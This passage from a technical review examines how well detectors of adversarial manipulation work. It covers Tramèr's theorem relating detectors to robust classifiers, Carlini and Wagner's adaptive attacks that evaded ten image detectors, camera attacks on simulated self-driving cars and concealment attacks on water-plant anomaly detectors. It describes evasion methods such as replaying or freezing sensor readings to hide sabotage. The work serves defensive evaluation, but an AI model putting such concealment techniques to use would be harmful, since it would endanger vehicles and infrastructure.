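3. The search may come across a different accepted image *x′* before it reaches *x*. The distance from *x* to *x′* is at most the distance from *x* to *x̂* plus the distance from *x̂* to *x′*, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
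4. The detector's guarantee covers every image within ε of *x*. Since the detector accepted *x′*, the label it gave must be *y*.

The classifier is therefore right wherever the detector is robust, so its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. Its error on unaltered images is no higher either. If the detector mislabels 5% of these images and raises false alarms on another 3%, the classifier repeats the 5% of wrong labels. On the other 3%, it searches nearby images and may find the right label, so its error is between 5% and 8%.

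Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, a receiver who gets 010 knows there was an error. If noise can flip two of the three bits, the receiver can't tell whether the original was 000 or 111. If noise can flip at most one, the original must have been 000. The code can detect up to two errors but correct only one, and the factor of two in the theorem arises for the same reason.

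The classifier is useless in practice because of the search it requires. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. If each value may move up to 4 brightness levels either way, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Shortcuts may find an accepted image sooner, but no known method guarantees this for a neural network.

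Proven limits on classifiers also become limits on detectors. Tramèr cites a result by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) that, for certain tasks, any classifier with few errors on unaltered inputs must have a high robust error at some size ε. Any detector with equally few errors on unaltered inputs must then have a high robust error at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 at this point, apparently by mistake, since the theorem supports only 2ε.)

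### Checking published claims

The theorem is mainly useful for checking whether a detector's reported accuracy is plausible. If a new detector really has 90% robust accuracy at size ε, then a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε/2 must exist, and researchers can compare that figure with the accuracy of the best classifiers they know.

Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the ordinary labelling error to get an upper limit on the robust error. This counts some images twice, so the real claims may be stronger than his figures. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier better than any then known. He calls the implied results far beyond the state of the art. That description fits nine of the twelve, which exceed it by at least 11 percentage points, but the other three exceed it by 2,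 4 and 7 points.

A detector by Miller and colleagues (2019) is a typical example of a large gap. They claimed at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of ℓ₂ size 2.9 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

Raghuram and colleagues (2021) made another claim that could not be right. They reported good detection on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for perturbations with an ℓ₂ size of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit's image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which leaves nothing abnormal to detect.

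Most of the papers got such figures by testing against fixed attacks not adapted to the detector, then treating the result as if it held for all attacks. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten detectors in 2017 by adapting the attack. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports the difference this made for one CIFAR-10 model with a reject option. The model's robust accuracy was 59.2% under a strong standard attack and 45.8% under an attack designed around the reject option.

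A claim that fails the check may still be true, because the implied classifier is slow, and slow classifiers can perhaps be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this because his construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and several results suggest that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images and still do poorly on new ones.

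Later work makes computing power look more important than this suggests, at least for training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, training a network to match human robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current at the time. The slow classifier does all its extra computation after training, so the estimate gives little reason to expect a large gain from that computation.

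### The records in 2026

The check is only as good as the comparison, and classifiers have improved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, showed a best robust accuracy of 65.87% on CIFAR-10 in late 2020, with each colour value allowed to move by 8/255 of the brightness range. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the records as they stood in mid-2026:

| Images | Perturbation size | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
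|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (ℓ₂) | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the records had not moved for about two years. All four records use MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. The leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks not adapted to each defence. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports a test with an adapted attack, but on a small network, where the method raised robust accuracy from 51.56% to between 53.56% and 55.26%. The record figures may therefore be somewhat too high, which would make the check more lenient, because a detector's claimed performance would have to be higher before it looked implausible.

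Even so, several of the old claims still exceed the records. The clearest cases are detectors by Yin and colleagues (2020), Lee and colleagues (2018), Li and colleagues (2019), and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017):

| Detector | Robust accuracy claimed | Size at which a classifier must match it | Best classifier at that size in Tramèr's comparison | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.85 (ℓ₂) | 66% | 87.28% at 0.5 |
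| Lee, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Li, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 76% | 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% at 4/255 |

In every row, the record was set with a smaller perturbation than the implied classifier would face, and a classifier's robust accuracy can only fall as the perturbation grows. The claim by Miller and colleagues is harder to judge today, because the leaderboard's ℓ₂ record was set with a perturbation only a third as large.

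The 2024 scaling study predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, about what people scored on the attacked images in its small human test. In roughly 10% of those images, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. By Tramèr's theorem, a claim that a detector scores well over 90% at 16/255 therefore implies that some classifier outperforms people at 8/255.

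### From a classifier back to a detector

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the defender can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If an attacker moves an image by ε, the midpoint between the original and the altered version is within ε/2 of both. A classifier that is robust on the original labels the midpoint correctly. If it mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ, and the detector rejects the altered image.

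This direction causes more errors on unaltered images. The record-holding CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.6% of them correctly but withstands attack on only 75.28%. Each image in the 18.3% gap has a differently labelled neighbour within 8/255, so the resulting detector would reject it even unaltered. At that rate, a car that checks ten frames a second would raise about 6,600 false alarms an hour.

*Certified* defences come with a mathematical proof of their robust accuracy, so the figure doesn't depend on how strong an attack was used to test them. This makes them a good test of whether the factor of two holds in practice. Tramèr found a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. When he doubled the perturbation sizes, the figures were 33% at 8/255 for classification and 32% at 16/255 for detection. The detector therefore covers perturbations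 twice as large at about the same accuracy, as the theorem suggests. Because it is also fast enough to use, detection has a real advantage here.

### When a rejection does harm

The definition of robust detection counts every rejection of an altered image as a success, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that when a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign, a person may need to step in. They tested a detector that rejected only 1.82% of unaltered MNIST images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% at a perturbation size of 0.4. For 99.3% of the test images, some change of size 0.02 or less caused a rejection, so an attacker could make the detector reject almost any image.

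A stricter definition requires the detector to label slightly perturbed inputs correctly and lets it reject only those with larger perturbations. Let *q* be the fraction of ε up to which it must give the right label. For two-class problems, a theorem by Chen and colleagues implies that a defender can build such a detector from a classifier that is robust at (1 + *q*)ε/2. When *q* is 0, this is Tramèr's ε/2. When *q* is one half, the classifier must be robust at 3ε/4. When *q* is 1, it must be robust at the full ε, so the option to reject brings no benefit. Detection therefore helps a defender less when false stops are more harmful, because *q* must then be larger.

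### Attackers with limited computing power

Tramèr's theorem applies only to detectors guaranteed to work against every possible perturbation, including those that nobody could find in practice. It does not cover a detector that some perturbations can fool, even if finding them is practically impossible.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed such a case with digital signatures. Every genuine input carries a short signature, and the detector rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input needs a new signature, and forging one would take an impossibly long search. But Tramèr's slow classifier does that kind of search, so it may find an altered input with a valid forged signature. The detector would accept that input and label it wrongly, so the proof fails.

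In the basic version, the defender keeps the signing key secret. Garg and colleagues also describe a version in which every input carries its own verification key, encoded so that an attacker would have to change a large part of the input to replace the key. They leave open whether anything similar could work for natural images. A camera that signed its images would not protect against a sticker on a road sign, because it would sign the altered scene too.

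### Patches and changes with no fixed size

The proof adds the distance from the original image to the altered one and the distance from the altered image to the accepted one. Tramèr points out that this step fails for patches, whose size researchers usually measure as the number of adjoining pixels they cover. If one patch of 100 pixels covers the top left corner of an image and another covers the bottom right, the combined change is not a patch of 200 pixels because the two areas don't touch, so a guarantee against single patches of any reasonable size doesn't cover it.

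A stronger requirement on the detector repairs the argument. Palumbo and colleagues describe perturbations as sets of permitted changes instead of distances, and show that a detector that withstands any two patches can be turned into a slow classifier that withstands any one. The classifier searches every image that differs from the received one by a single patch. The original is among them, and every other candidate differs from the original by at most two patches. The theorem doesn't apply to a detector that is claimed to catch only single patches, so it gives no reason by itself to doubt an impressive result for such a detector.

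Some manipulations, such as the road patch that looks like dirt, have no natural size limit. If the attacker may change anything, the theorem still holds but isn't useful, because robust accuracy is meaningless when the attacker can replace the whole image with a genuine picture of something else.

*Beyond Perturbations* (2020) gives guarantees without limiting the size of the perturbation, but the learner must receive the incoming images, without labels, before it classifies or rejects them. It searches for classifiers that label all the training examples correctly but disagree with its main classifier as much as possible on the new images, and it accepts only images on which they all agree. The guarantees involve a trade-off between wrong labels and rejections.

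So far the method has not worked well for photographs. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked a version of it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy was at best 14.5%, at a setting where it rejected nothing. Their own method, which also learns from the incoming images but assumes a limit on the size of the perturbation, reached 73.9%. They applied Tramèr's check and found this result below the limit of 79%. A car would have trouble using either method, because it can't collect a batch of images and retrain before it brakes.

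### A second sensor

Suppose the detector also receives a radar reading that the attacker cannot alter. Tramèr does not discuss this case, but his theorem holds for any distance metric, so we can extend it. We can treat the image and the radar reading as one input. We define the distance between two inputs as the distance between their images if the radar readings match, and as some value above ε if they don't. The attacker can then change only the image, and every step of the proof still holds.

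The result is a slow classifier that also has the radar reading. If the radar alone can tell whether the road ahead is blocked 95% of the time, a classifier that ignores the camera has 95% robust accuracy against image changes of any size. A detector with the same accuracy would therefore not imply a breakthrough, and the best results for camera images alone would be the wrong comparison.

How much the second sensor helps depends on what it reveals about the label. A radar that measures distance and speed can detect an obstacle on a road that the camera reports as empty, and checks that compare sensors rely on such contradictions. But radar can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed-limit sign of the same size and material, so it adds almost nothing to that decision. A claim to detect perturbed signs using both sensors must therefore be tested by the same comparison as a claim based on the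 camera alone.

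## Laboratory tests of detectors for manipulated camera images

Researchers usually test an image detector by altering some images from a standard collection with a published attack, then counting how many altered and unaltered images raise an alarm. The result depends heavily on the attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined two detectors that caught at least 98% of altered images when the attacker did not account for them, but every attack succeeded when the attacker did.

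### Four signals of tampering

The most direct approach is to train a neural network to tell genuine images from attacked ones. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier itself an extra label for attacked images, Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on the pixels, and Metzen and colleagues trained one on the values inside the classifier. Such a network can pick up differences that nobody would think to look for. But it learns them from the attacks in its training set, and a new attack may not produce the same differences.

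Other detectors measure what is statistically normal for genuine images. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from those that vary most among genuine images to those that hardly vary at all. They found that attacked images put unusual weight on the last patterns. Feinman and colleagues looked instead at *h*(*x*), the values in the last layer before the network chooses a label. They compared these with the values for the training images *s*₁ to *s*ₙ that carry the chosen label:

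*D*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ exp(−‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*s*ᵢ)‖² / σ²)

σ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If a perturbation makes the network label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the network's internal values for that image may still differ from those for genuine speed-limit signs. If they do, *D*(*x*) is low and the detector raises an alarm.

A third method, called feature squeezing, simplifies the image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. For example, the detector can round the 256 brightness levels to 8 steps, each 32 levels wide. This usually removes a perturbation of at most 8 levels, while a real stop sign remains recognizable. If the classifier labels the image "speed limit" before the rounding and "stop" after it, the first label probably depended on the perturbation. Rounding can also change the label of genuine images with faint detail, which causes false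 alarms.

Ensemble detectors compare the answers of several networks, since a perturbation computed for one network may not fool the others. Feinman and colleagues found a cheap substitute in *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in a network layer. They ran the same image through the network many times with different units off, and measured how much the answers varied:

*U*(*x*) = average of ‖*F*ᵣ(*x*)‖² − ‖average of *F*ᵣ(*x*)‖²

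*F*ᵣ(*x*) is the list of label probabilities in run *r*. *U* is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half the runs give "stop" a probability of 1 and the other half give "speed limit" a probability of 1.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used the MNIST digits, on which their classifier was 99.4% accurate, and the CIFAR-10 photographs, on which it was 91.5% accurate. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its method but had to develop attacks on a copy trained on different images.

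The basic attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label. For the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner also required the altered image to get past the detector. The table gives the results for six of the detectors. Its last column shows the average ℓ₂ size of the change, first for an unprotected classifier and then for one with the detector.

| Detector | Images | Attacker unaware of the detector | Fully informed attacker | Size of the change |
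|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 100% succeed | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 98% caught | 100% succeed | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on internal values (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught | evades the detector | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Similarity of internal values (Feinman) | MNIST | caught, no rate given | evades the detector | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% caught | 98% succeed | 2.05 → 3.68 |
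| Blurring the image (Li) | MNIST | 80% no longer mislabelled | evades the defence | no increase |

Of the ten defences, the blur defence is the most similar to feature squeezing, but it only blurs the image before classification and does not compare the network's outputs for the original and blurred images. It failed because blurring is a fixed calculation, so the attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network.

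Each of the remaining four detectors either did poorly even against attacks not designed to evade it or worked only on digits. Li and colleagues had reported that the first stage of a detector based on internal values caught 80% of altered images with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, that stage caught 62% of altered digits and flagged 37% of genuine ones. The complete detector, which flags an image if any stage does, flagged 92% of genuine digits.

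Hendrycks and Gimpel's method detected attacked digits, but for a reason specific to MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of an empty frame, so the pixels along the border are nearly always zero. The attack put small values there, and these showed up in the last principal components. CIFAR-10 photographs have no empty border, and the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared when the method was tested on them.

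The dropout detector held up best. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of the unaware attacker's images and forced the informed attacker to make changes about five times as large, though still too small to see. (The May 2017 preprint put the increase at 95%.) Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed against this detector made it look much stronger than it was, because it still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to how they had set up the search. When they searched instead for images that fooled many random versions of the network, they succeeded 98% of the time.

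Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Grosse's detector on separate halves of the data and let the attacker practise on one. The resulting images fooled the other copy 98% of the time. They needed an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an unprotected classifier when the attacker also had to practise on a copy.

The false-alarm setting in these tests favoured the defender. Carlini and Wagner allowed the detector to reject up to half of all genuine images, and designed attacks that it would still catch no more than half the time, which is no better than guessing. They thought a real defender would need a false-alarm rate well below 1%. At that setting, the detectors would miss even more attacks.

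### What "99% detection" leaves out

Metzen's detector caught 99% of images altered by two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of genuine ones. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector defeated it.

A detection rate also needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting, at minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some recent papers fix a higher rate. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) and *Learning to Verify* (2026) give results at 5%, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for 2%. On a camera that delivers ten frames a second, a 5% rate means 30 false alarms a minute, and a 2% rate means 12.

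Some scores, such as precision (the share of alarms that are real), also depend on the proportion of test images that are attacked. *Sparse Autoencoders* reports precision on a test set in which half the images are attacked. On such a set, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 2% of clean images has a precision of 98%, but its precision would be far lower on the road, where attacks are rare.

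*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on one attack, tests it on four others, and reports that performance remains strong. This is good evidence that the detector has learned more than the marks of a single attack. However, the four attacks do not take the detector into account, so the result does not show how well it would work against someone trying to evade it. The paper therefore tests a detector-aware attack separately.

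### Adaptive tests since 2020

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence often attacked it themselves before publishing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that these tests were typically incomplete. They circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, whose developers had all tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks always need careful tuning by hand.

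They chose the thirteen to illustrate different kinds of defence, so the result is not a failure rate for image detectors in general. It does mean a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence of security. A developer whose first attack fails has little incentive to try a second or third, and Carlini and Wagner's experience with dropout shows how much a second attempt can change the result.

Results from the last two years are mixed. *A Few Large Shifts* describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a classifier. In its adaptive test, the attacker had full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 20.72 to 23.39%, depending on how much weight the attack gave to avoiding detection.

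*Learning to Verify* compares several detectors on three collections of small images, testing each against an adaptive attack that targets its own score. It reports that its new detector caught a substantial portion of successful attacks, and that attackers bypassed it much less often than they bypassed the other detectors. The method is named after the "signatures" used in training, but a version without them had a larger area under the ROC curve in the adaptive tests, so the signatures may not be what makes the detector hard to bypass.

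*Stateful* detectors remember the images sent to a classifier and raise an alarm when many similar ones arrive. They are meant to catch attackers who cannot see inside the classifier and must send it thousands of trial images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested two standard attacks of this kind on ImageNet. Neither attack ever succeeded against the new detector, but they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against an older one, Blacklight, after an average of about 23,000 and 41,000 trial images respectively.

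An adaptive attack got past the new detector, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper argues that this defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack. That is true if the attacker needs the change to stay invisible, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign usually doesn't. Stateful detection would also be hard to use in a car, because an attacker can practise on a separate copy of the software and show the car only the finished sticker, and because a car's camera produces long runs of similar images even when there is no attack.

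### A detector for self-driving software

A wrong label on one photograph is not enough to predict how a car would drive. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the simulator CARLA. These models turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The attacks changed only the camera images, and the other sensors kept working.

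Sahu and colleagues simulated three attacks. The blur attack imitates the effect of sound waves disturbing a camera's image stabilizer. The interference attack adds coloured strips like those that electromagnetic signals can cause by interfering with a camera's circuits. The ghost-object attack changes pixels by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels to make object detectors report things that are not there.

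The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The table gives the scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame / 4th / 11th | Interfuser: every frame / 4th / 11th |
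|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.13 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
| Ghost objects, 4 levels | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
| Ghost objects, 8 levels | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Interference, high severity | 0.26 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

Both models drove very badly under continuous blur. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. The other attacks had less consistent effects. Severe interference on every fourth frame did not harm Transfuser, but the same interference on every eleventh frame cut its score to 21.6. Interfuser scored higher in some attacked runs than in the normal one, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

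All these runs used a single 1,130-metre route, and Sahu and colleagues report one score for each setting. They note that a small change in one command can alter everything that follows, and that the simulator has some randomness. Differences between individual settings may therefore be due to chance, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large for that.

Sahu and colleagues' detector, also called AD², is a small neural network that checks for contradictions between three overlapping camera views and between one frame and the next. They trained it on 11,210 samples and tested it on 4,450 from a different route, of which 1,780 were unaltered. It missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. An earlier detector, CyberDet, missed 1.1% of the attacked samples and flagged 2.5% of the unaltered ones. A statistical method not trained on attacked images could separate blurred images from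 genuine ones, but not the two subtler attacks.

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test could still raise many in use. With none in 1,780 independent samples, the true rate could be as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence), or about 120 false alarms an hour at the simulator's 20 frames a second. The uncertainty is larger than this because samples taken a second apart on one route resemble each other. Sahu and colleagues also do not mention a range of weather in their description of the data.

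The detector was trained and tested on the same three attacks, and no attacker adapted to it. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an adaptive attack would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disrupt. This is plausible for blur and interference, but less convincing for the ghost-object attack, which changes the digital image directly rather than through sound or radio waves.

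### Altered stop signs and bad weather

Fog, rain and obstructions make image classifiers less certain, so a detector that relies on disagreement between networks may mistake them for an attack. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured such disagreement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An ensemble detector would have to distinguish the disagreement they measured from disagreement caused by an attack, though they did not test an attack detector.

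Five object-detection networks looked for a stop sign as a simulated car approached at 30 miles an hour. For a safe stop, their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres. Their disagreement is the standard deviation of the five confidences. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.38.

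Vassilev and colleagues first tested 972 combinations of weather and obstructions, then another 1,056 with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including altered signs. Of the weather conditions, fog and low light did the most harm. The table shows five of the scenes they describe in detail.

| Scene | Sign altered? | Average confidence at 25.55 m | As the car came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
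| Clear weather, ambulance partly hiding the sign | No | about 0 | Wide disagreement until 10.55 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | No | 0.70 | Wide disagreement and unstable confidence until about 8 m |
| Clear weather, high sun | Yes | 0.40 | Unstable confidence until about 8 m |
| Clear weather, sun glare | Yes | 0.40 | Wide disagreement and unstable confidence until about 8 m |
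| Fog and low sun | Yes | 0.02 | Wide disagreement, with the threshold reached at 11–12 m |

The genuine sign behind a tree in the rain and the altered sign in glare produced much the same pattern. An ensemble detector sensitive enough to flag the altered sign would probably flag the genuine one too. We cannot estimate from these experiments how often this would happen on real roads, because Vassilev and colleagues chose conditions to cover a wide range, not to match how often each occurs. A designer could raise the alarm threshold in bad weather to avoid false alarms, but an attacker could then wait for rain, when the detector would be less likely to flag an altered sign.

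The evidence for glare is weaker than for rain, fog and obstructions. The sign in the glare scene was also altered, and the average confidence at the stopping distance was the same as for the altered sign under a high sun. The simulator's sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as night in other scenes.

The networks can also agree when they are wrong. As the car approached the altered sign under a high sun, their average confidence fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres, and they largely agreed on this low value. An ensemble detector would probably not have raised an alarm at that point.

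Two drives with a real car produced similar patterns when a person partly blocked an unaltered stop sign. At 10 miles an hour, average confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, and disagreement rose sharply before the networks recovered, so an ensemble detector might well have reported an attack. At 25 miles an hour, such a detector would have given no warning, because all five networks agreed that there was no stop sign until the car was within its 19-metre stopping distance.

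## Laboratory tests of detectors that compare sensors with physics or with one another

The five networks that looked for a stop sign could all be wrong at once because they used the same camera image. A *consistency check* adds other information by comparing a reading with another sensor's, with past readings or with the laws of motion.

A water tank shows why this makes an attack harder. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and 5 cubic metres of water flow in every hour while 3 flow out. The level must then rise by 1 metre an hour:

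change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area

An attacker can hide the tank's rising level by reporting a constant one, but this contradicts the two flow meters, which show more water entering than leaving. Reporting an outflow of 5 cubic metres instead of 3 makes the figures for this tank agree, but the outflow feeds the next tank, whose figures then disagree. The attacker has to keep falsifying readings until every equation balances, which is impossible if they cannot alter one of the necessary sensors.

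This protection exists only if the detector actually checks the equation and the equation involves the quantity the attacker wants to change. In laboratory tests, detectors have failed to meet each of these conditions.

### Water plants: reconstructing normal readings

Much of the evidence comes from two small plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT treats water in six stages, and WADI distributes it. Researchers ran SWaT normally for seven days and attacked it 36 times over the next four. They recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second. For WADI, they recorded 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. A third dataset, BATADAL, contains 43 readings every 15 minutes from a simulated water network.

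A reconstruction detector is a neural network that learns to reproduce the readings it receives. Engineers train it only on normal operation, so it learns which levels, flows and pump states go together. Its score is the average squared difference between the *n* readings *x*ᵢ and the network's versions of them *x̂*ᵢ:

score = (1/*n*) Σ (*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

If a tank level doesn't fit the flows around it, the network tends to reproduce it badly, and the score rises.

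Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested a reconstruction-based detector on the WADI and BATADAL datasets. It missed 32% of the attacked readings on WADI and 40% on BATADAL, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on both. These rates are for individual readings, so the detector can miss a third of the readings in an attack and still raise an alarm during it.

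In a seven-hour live run on WADI without any attack, the detector raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes. It was therefore in alarm for about 5% of the time, but an operator would have had only two events to investigate. That rate is equivalent to about seven false alarms a day.

Erba and colleagues then assumed an attacker who has already disturbed the plant and wants to hide the effects. The attacker alters readings on their way from the plant's controllers to the supervisory computer, where the detector runs. One method replays normal readings from an earlier day. Another uses full knowledge of the detector to adjust readings until the detector's score falls. A third requires no knowledge of the detector's internals and uses a second neural network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

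| Readings the attacker can alter | Method | Miss rate, BATADAL | Miss rate, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 40% | 32% |
| All | Replay | 100% | 93% |
| All | Adjustment with full knowledge | 86% | 93% |
| All | Second neural network | 86% | 69% |
| Those of one controller | Replay | 64% | 36% |
| Those of one controller | Adjustment with full knowledge | 66% | 88% |
| Those of one controller | Second neural network | 66% | 64% |

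A complete replay works because old readings from the same moment agree with one another. A partial replay mixes old readings with current ones, and on BATADAL it usually caused more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 readings. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails if the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings.

Their results only partly support this. Replaying the readings of a single BATADAL controller raised the miss rate from 40% to 64%, and replaying three or more well-chosen sensors on WADI also helped the attacker. Which sensors the attacker controls probably matters more than how many. One controller's sensors measure the same part of the plant, so their old readings are still consistent with one another.

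An attacker with full knowledge of the detector needed to alter only 4 of WADI's 82 readings to raise the miss rate to 88%. In a live test on the plant, the detector caught four of five disturbances when they were not concealed, but none when the attacker could alter every reading to conceal them.

### Detectors that accepted a frozen plant

In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four detectors of other kinds. They replaced the readings during each attack with simple substitutes, such as the sensor's long-term average or a replay of old normal data. The attacker did not need equations describing the plant or any knowledge of the detector.

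| Detector | Data | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, no concealment | Miss rate, constant readings | Miss rate, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one sensor over time | SWaT, one level sensor | 9% | 37% | 94% | 93% |
| Prediction from one sensor's past, with CUSUM | BATADAL, one pressure sensor | 1% | 72% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Learned rules linking sensors and actuators | BATADAL, all 43 readings | 2% | 53% | 99.95% | 98.7% |
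| Classifier trained on normal and sabotaged runs | Simulated SWaT, three sensors | 4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates are for the original data. On SWaT, the rate fell slightly, to 7%, when the attacker reported constant readings.

The first detector had learned which values the level sensor usually reports, but not how the level can change. The second predicts each reading from earlier ones, so it can easily predict a constant reading. Azzam and colleagues suggest that a detector like the first might still catch their slow attack on a chemical reactor, which the chi-squared detector missed.

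The third detector's failure is the most surprising, because it is meant to check how all the readings relate. Many of its rules apply only when something happens, such as a pump starting, so the detector stopped applying them when every reading was constant. An attacker who controlled only 4 of the 43 readings could still raise the miss rate to about 99%. Reporting pump states that don't exist also defeated most of the rules, because no rule covered them. A simple check for impossible values would have caught this.

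Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the second and third detectors from published descriptions, and couldn't reproduce the third one's original results on SWaT or WADI. But the failure on constant readings follows from how the rules work, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of how they rebuilt the detectors.

The fourth detector did much better. It uses the values of three sensors together, at points 100 time steps apart, and it learned from examples of sabotage as well as normal operation. It caught 96% of attacked readings when the attacker replayed one of the three sensors, and 77% when the attacker replayed two. Only a replay of all three defeated it. This is good evidence that comparing sensors with one another can work, but the data came from a simulator, and engineers can rarely collect examples of sabotage from a working plant.

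Engineers can also write or extract physical rules, such as the water balance of each tank. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses such rules to screen training data that several plants share. On WADI, its default rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks, counting an attack as covered if more than 1% of its readings broke a rule. On SWaT, loosening the criteria for accepting a rule added more water balances. One attack that the narrower set had missed then broke a rule in 89% of its readings, while unmanipulated data broke rules only 0.36% of the time. The criteria were loosened after the attack was missed, so the improvement is not an independent test. Still, the low rate for unmanipulated data suggests that well-chosen balances can detect attacks with few false alarms.

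All of these tests contain far more attacks than a plant would normally experience. *SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12% of the readings in SWaT's test data are attacked. At that rate, about half of the alarms from the first detector in the table are real. If one reading in 1,000 were attacked, about 0.7% of its alarms would be real.

### Single messages on a car's network

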